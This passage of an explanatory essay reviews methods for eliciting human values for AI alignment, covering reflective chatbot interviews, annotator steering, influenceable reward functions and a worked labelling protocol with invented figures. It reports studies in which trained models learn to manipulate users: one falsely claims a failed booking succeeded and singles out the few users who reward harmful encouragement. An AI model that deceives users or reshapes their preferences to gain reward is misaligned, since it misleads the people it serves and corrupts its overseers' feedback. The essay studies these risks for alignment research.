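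The team tried this with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive prompts, such as a request for advice about abortion. According to a LessWrong post, *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, 89.1% of the participants felt well represented. This is an encouraging sign that they endorsed the results, but people whom the chatbot had talked into a value might feel well represented too. The designers argue that a rousing speech can't easily get people to claim values they have never used in their own choices. This is a reasonable response to worries about slogans, but it doesn't rule out influence from the chatbot that asks the questions and writes the card.

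Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested whether reflection helps a model predict one person's judgments. Twenty-one people at the University of Waterloo judged whether a computer-controlled character picking apples was behaving respectfully toward its neighbors. A chatbot guessed which features of the behavior each person was using, suggested others to consider and asked for a response. Everyone then labeled 50 scenarios. A language model that had read the whole dialogue predicted the labels with 68% accuracy (adjusted for unequal numbers of "respectful" and "disrespectful" labels), compared with 59% for one that had seen only the example scenarios and the person's comments on them. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas for self-driving cars, and accuracy was 65% with the whole dialogue and 53% without it.

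Blair and colleagues conclude that structured reflection helps people communicate their preferences. But participants gave all their labels after the dialogue, and several had changed their definition of respect when the chatbot suggested alternatives. If those suggestions shaped the labels, a model given the suggestions will predict the labels better. Having participants label half the scenarios before the dialogue would help test whether it revealed existing preferences. If the dialogue also improved predictions of those earlier labels, it probably did.

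*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did collect an answer beforehand, asking 400 people to describe the social media feed they wanted. A random half then answered a chatbot's questions about the feed's purpose, topics and tone, while the others got written tips and wrote a new description. Everyone compared a feed built from their first description with one built after the interview or tips, both made of real posts. Among those interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed and 29% the original, compared with 33% and 28% among those given tips.

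Some of this improvement looks like the discovery of preferences people already had. One person had asked for sports scores and highlights. When the chatbot asked which sports, the person named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts, and later complained that the original feed was mostly soccer. The chatbot hardly needed to challenge the person, who knew the answer but hadn't thought to give it.

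However, interviewed people also rated the posts in their original feeds lower than the people with written tips rated theirs. Since Popowski and colleagues assigned the groups at random, the interview itself probably changed people's standards. They may have realized what they wanted, or answering detailed questions about tone and relevance may have made them harder to please.

*Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) describes a dialogue system that is closer to Socrates' method. A language model points out apparent conflicts between a person's claims, and the person can withdraw a claim, refine it or reject the objection. Allen tried it in one session with an expert who had helped write a technical standard for recording where data comes from. Six of the model's seven challenges matched problems that the standard's designers had documented, and the expert withdrew one claim. This shows that a model can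 find sensible objections, but the expert probably knew most of them already, and the subject was data rather than values. Allen thinks knowledge takes shape as people express and negotiate it, and he doesn't claim to uncover prior beliefs.

Blair, Popowski and Allen did not test for steering. Such a test would need only two more versions of each chatbot. For instance, one version of the respect chatbot could suggest features that favor staying off other people's land, and another could suggest features that favor sharing. If people's definitions differed depending on which version they used, the labels would partly reflect the chatbot's suggestions.

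### When a system gains by changing people

These chatbots may steer people by accident. A chatbot trained on the answers it gets can also learn to steer people, because changing what they want may be easier than satisfying them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalized this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard reinforcement learning uses one fixed function to score everything the system does, but in their version the score also depends on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

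In one of their examples, an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. He hates this at first, so the first one costs the system 100 points. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that earns 100. After three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and converting Bob has paid off. The result depends on whose opinion counts:

- If Bob's opinion at each moment counts, the system gains by converting him.
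- If only his initial opinion counts, the system leaves him alone. But if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts.
- If only his final opinion counts, the system can do whatever it likes to him along the way, provided he approves at the end.

Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the last of these, because annotators judge a reply after it may have influenced them. The comparison is loose, since most annotators judge a reply only once, which leaves little time to change them. The risk of changing people is greater with a chatbot that questions the same people at length and learns from their responses.

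Rewarding a system for predicting people's answers may be enough to make it change their preferences. A developer might train a chatbot to question people in ways that make their final choices as predictable as possible. Someone who weighs honesty against a dying father's wishes case by case is hard to predict. The chatbot could learn how she weighs them or persuade her that honesty always comes first. Either would improve its predictions, and the measure that Blair and colleagues used couldn't distinguish between the two.

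*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) traces this worry to work from 2020 on systems that predict users' behavior, and extends it from individuals to whole populations. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) similarly argues that on social media, a system trained on behavior will favor content that provokes quick emotional reactions, because they are easier to predict than considered ones.

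In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can learn to manipulate users without being told to. They trained a small language model to get positive feedback from simulated users. When it failed to book a trip, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to ask whether the user really wanted to go. In another setting, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, and the model learned to recognize them and behave normally with everyone else. The simulated users were language models, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the scenarios were unrealistic.

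The 2% result is a problem for the steering test. If a chatbot moves 2% of people by 40 points and no one else, the average moves by only 0.8 points, which is too small for most studies to detect. Researchers should also look at the largest individual changes and check whether changes that large are more common than in an unchallenged group.

Training over several rounds adds another difficulty. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a loop in which users' choices train a system, its output shifts their preferences, and their new choices train the next version. Labels could then become more consistent between rounds because the system has changed the preferences of the people who supply them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes the same point about everyday use. Someone who keeps choosing the same thing may always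 have liked it, or may have come to like it through earlier exposure.

### Which answer to store

The first answer is easy to collect, and the challenge can't have influenced it. But first answers include misreadings and hasty judgments, and relying on them alone can hold people to views they were about to drop. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a man who endorses unhealthy ways of thinking when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. The chatbot may keep encouraging these ways of thinking even if he would soon have questioned them himself.

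The answer a person gives after being challenged may correct such mistakes. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* argues that people's values improve as they learn, and that averaging everyone's current answers discards that learning. But a developer who stores only the later answer is trusting the questioner. If the questions turn out to have been slanted, the developer cannot recover what people thought before.

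The best policy is therefore to store both answers, along with the exact challenge and any objection. This takes little extra work once someone has done the questioning, and it lets developers change their minds later about which answer to use. They still need a rule for training when the two answers conflict. Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious standard they call *unambiguous desirability*. A system may influence someone only if the result is at least as good, by every set of preferences she could end up with, as if the system had done nothing.

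Under this standard, developers would rely mainly on labels that people's answers support both before and after a challenge. Carroll and colleagues warn that their standard may sometimes permit only inaction. Deleting every label that changed would cause a similar problem, because the model would then learn mostly from easy questions. It makes more sense to give uncertain labels less weight.

### A worked example with 1,000 annotators

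The following protocol puts these ideas together for the two replies about the dying father. All the results are invented.

**Rating and read-back.** Each of 1,000 annotators rates the pair from 0 (B is much better) to 100 (A is much better), or ticks "no opinion". After a few unrelated tasks, they see both replies again and rate them without seeing their first rating. If the two ratings differ by more than 15 points, they see both and pick the one they meant, if they can. Suppose 40 people have no opinion and 60 can't say which rating they meant. The developer marks these 100 as undecided before any challenge begins, which leaves 900 people with a confirmed first rating.

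After 900 annotators rate two replies, A and B, a computer divides them into three equal groups without using their first ratings. One group reads an argument for A, another reads an argument for B, and the third rereads the replies without an argument. Several people write arguments of similar length for each side, and the developer doesn't reward anyone, human or AI, for changing answers. Annotators can say what is wrong with the argument before they rate the pair again.

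A month later, everyone rates the pair again, with no argument and no reminder of their earlier ratings. Those who have changed sides since their first rating then see both arguments, learn which one they were given and say which answer they stand by. Suppose 80 people, spread evenly across the groups, don't come back.

The average changes from the first rating are:

| | Argued for A | Argued for B | No argument | Steering | Common shift |
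|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the challenge | +9 | −5 | +1 | 7 | 1 |
| A month later | +4 | −2 | +1 | 3 | 0 |

If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for steering is about 1.6 points right after the challenge and 1.7 points a month later. So people's answers still depend on which argument they happened to read, and there is no sign that being challenged moved everyone the same way.

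That dependence would carry over into training. Suppose that right after the challenge, 72% of the people who read the argument for A favor A, as do 57% of those who read the argument for B and 63% of those who weren't challenged. The Bradley-Terry gaps would be 0.94, 0.28 and 0.53. The reward for honesty would be more than three times as large if a developer used only the argument for A than if they used only the argument for B.

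The developer should also decide beforehand how much steering is acceptable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences, compared with a suitable baseline. The developer might allow 5 points of steering after a month. The estimate is 3 points and the upper end of its margin of error is 4.7, so the batch just passes. If it had failed, the developer would have discarded the later answers and trained on the confirmed first ratings alone.

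Since the batch passed, the first rating normally supplies the label, and the later ratings determine its weight:

| What the annotator did | People | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the same side throughout, with first and last ratings within 15 points | 520 | First answer | 1 |
| Ended on the original side, but switched in between or moved more than 15 points | 170 | First answer | 0.5 |
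| Changed sides and stood by the new answer after seeing both arguments | 60 | New answer | 0.5 |
| Didn't come back | 80 | First answer | 0.5 |
| Changed sides and didn't stand by the new answer | 70 | Undecided | 0 |
| Had no opinion, or couldn't confirm a first rating | 100 | Undecided | 0 |

The 15-point limit follows a rule of thumb from Ghafouri and colleagues. They recommend setting the limit, where possible, based on how much careful annotators vary on easy cases. The half weights are a judgment call, and the developer should test whether other values change the result.

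Suppose these labels add up to a weight of 425 for A and 250 for B. A's share is 425/675, or 63%, and the gap is ln(425/250), or 0.53, the same as in the unchallenged group. The developer should compare the two groups every time, because the rule can reintroduce steering. The argument for A was stronger, so it will have shaken more people who started with B, and their labels will have lost weight. If the weighted share for A were 70% among people who read that argument and 63% among those who read none, the safer choice would be to train on the unchallenged group's first answers.

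The developer shouldn't count the 170 undecided people as votes for a tie, because that would train the reward model to score A and B as equally good. The developer can leave them out of the scores and record their number alongside the pair. If many people are undecided about a question like this one, the developer has a reason to train the chatbot to ask the user what her father said and why before it recommends either course.

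Few developers could afford to do this for every pair. For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a lighter check in which annotators see 5% to 8% of their items twice. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 job. Developers could then save the full protocol for pairs on which annotators contradict themselves or whose replies reflect different priorities.
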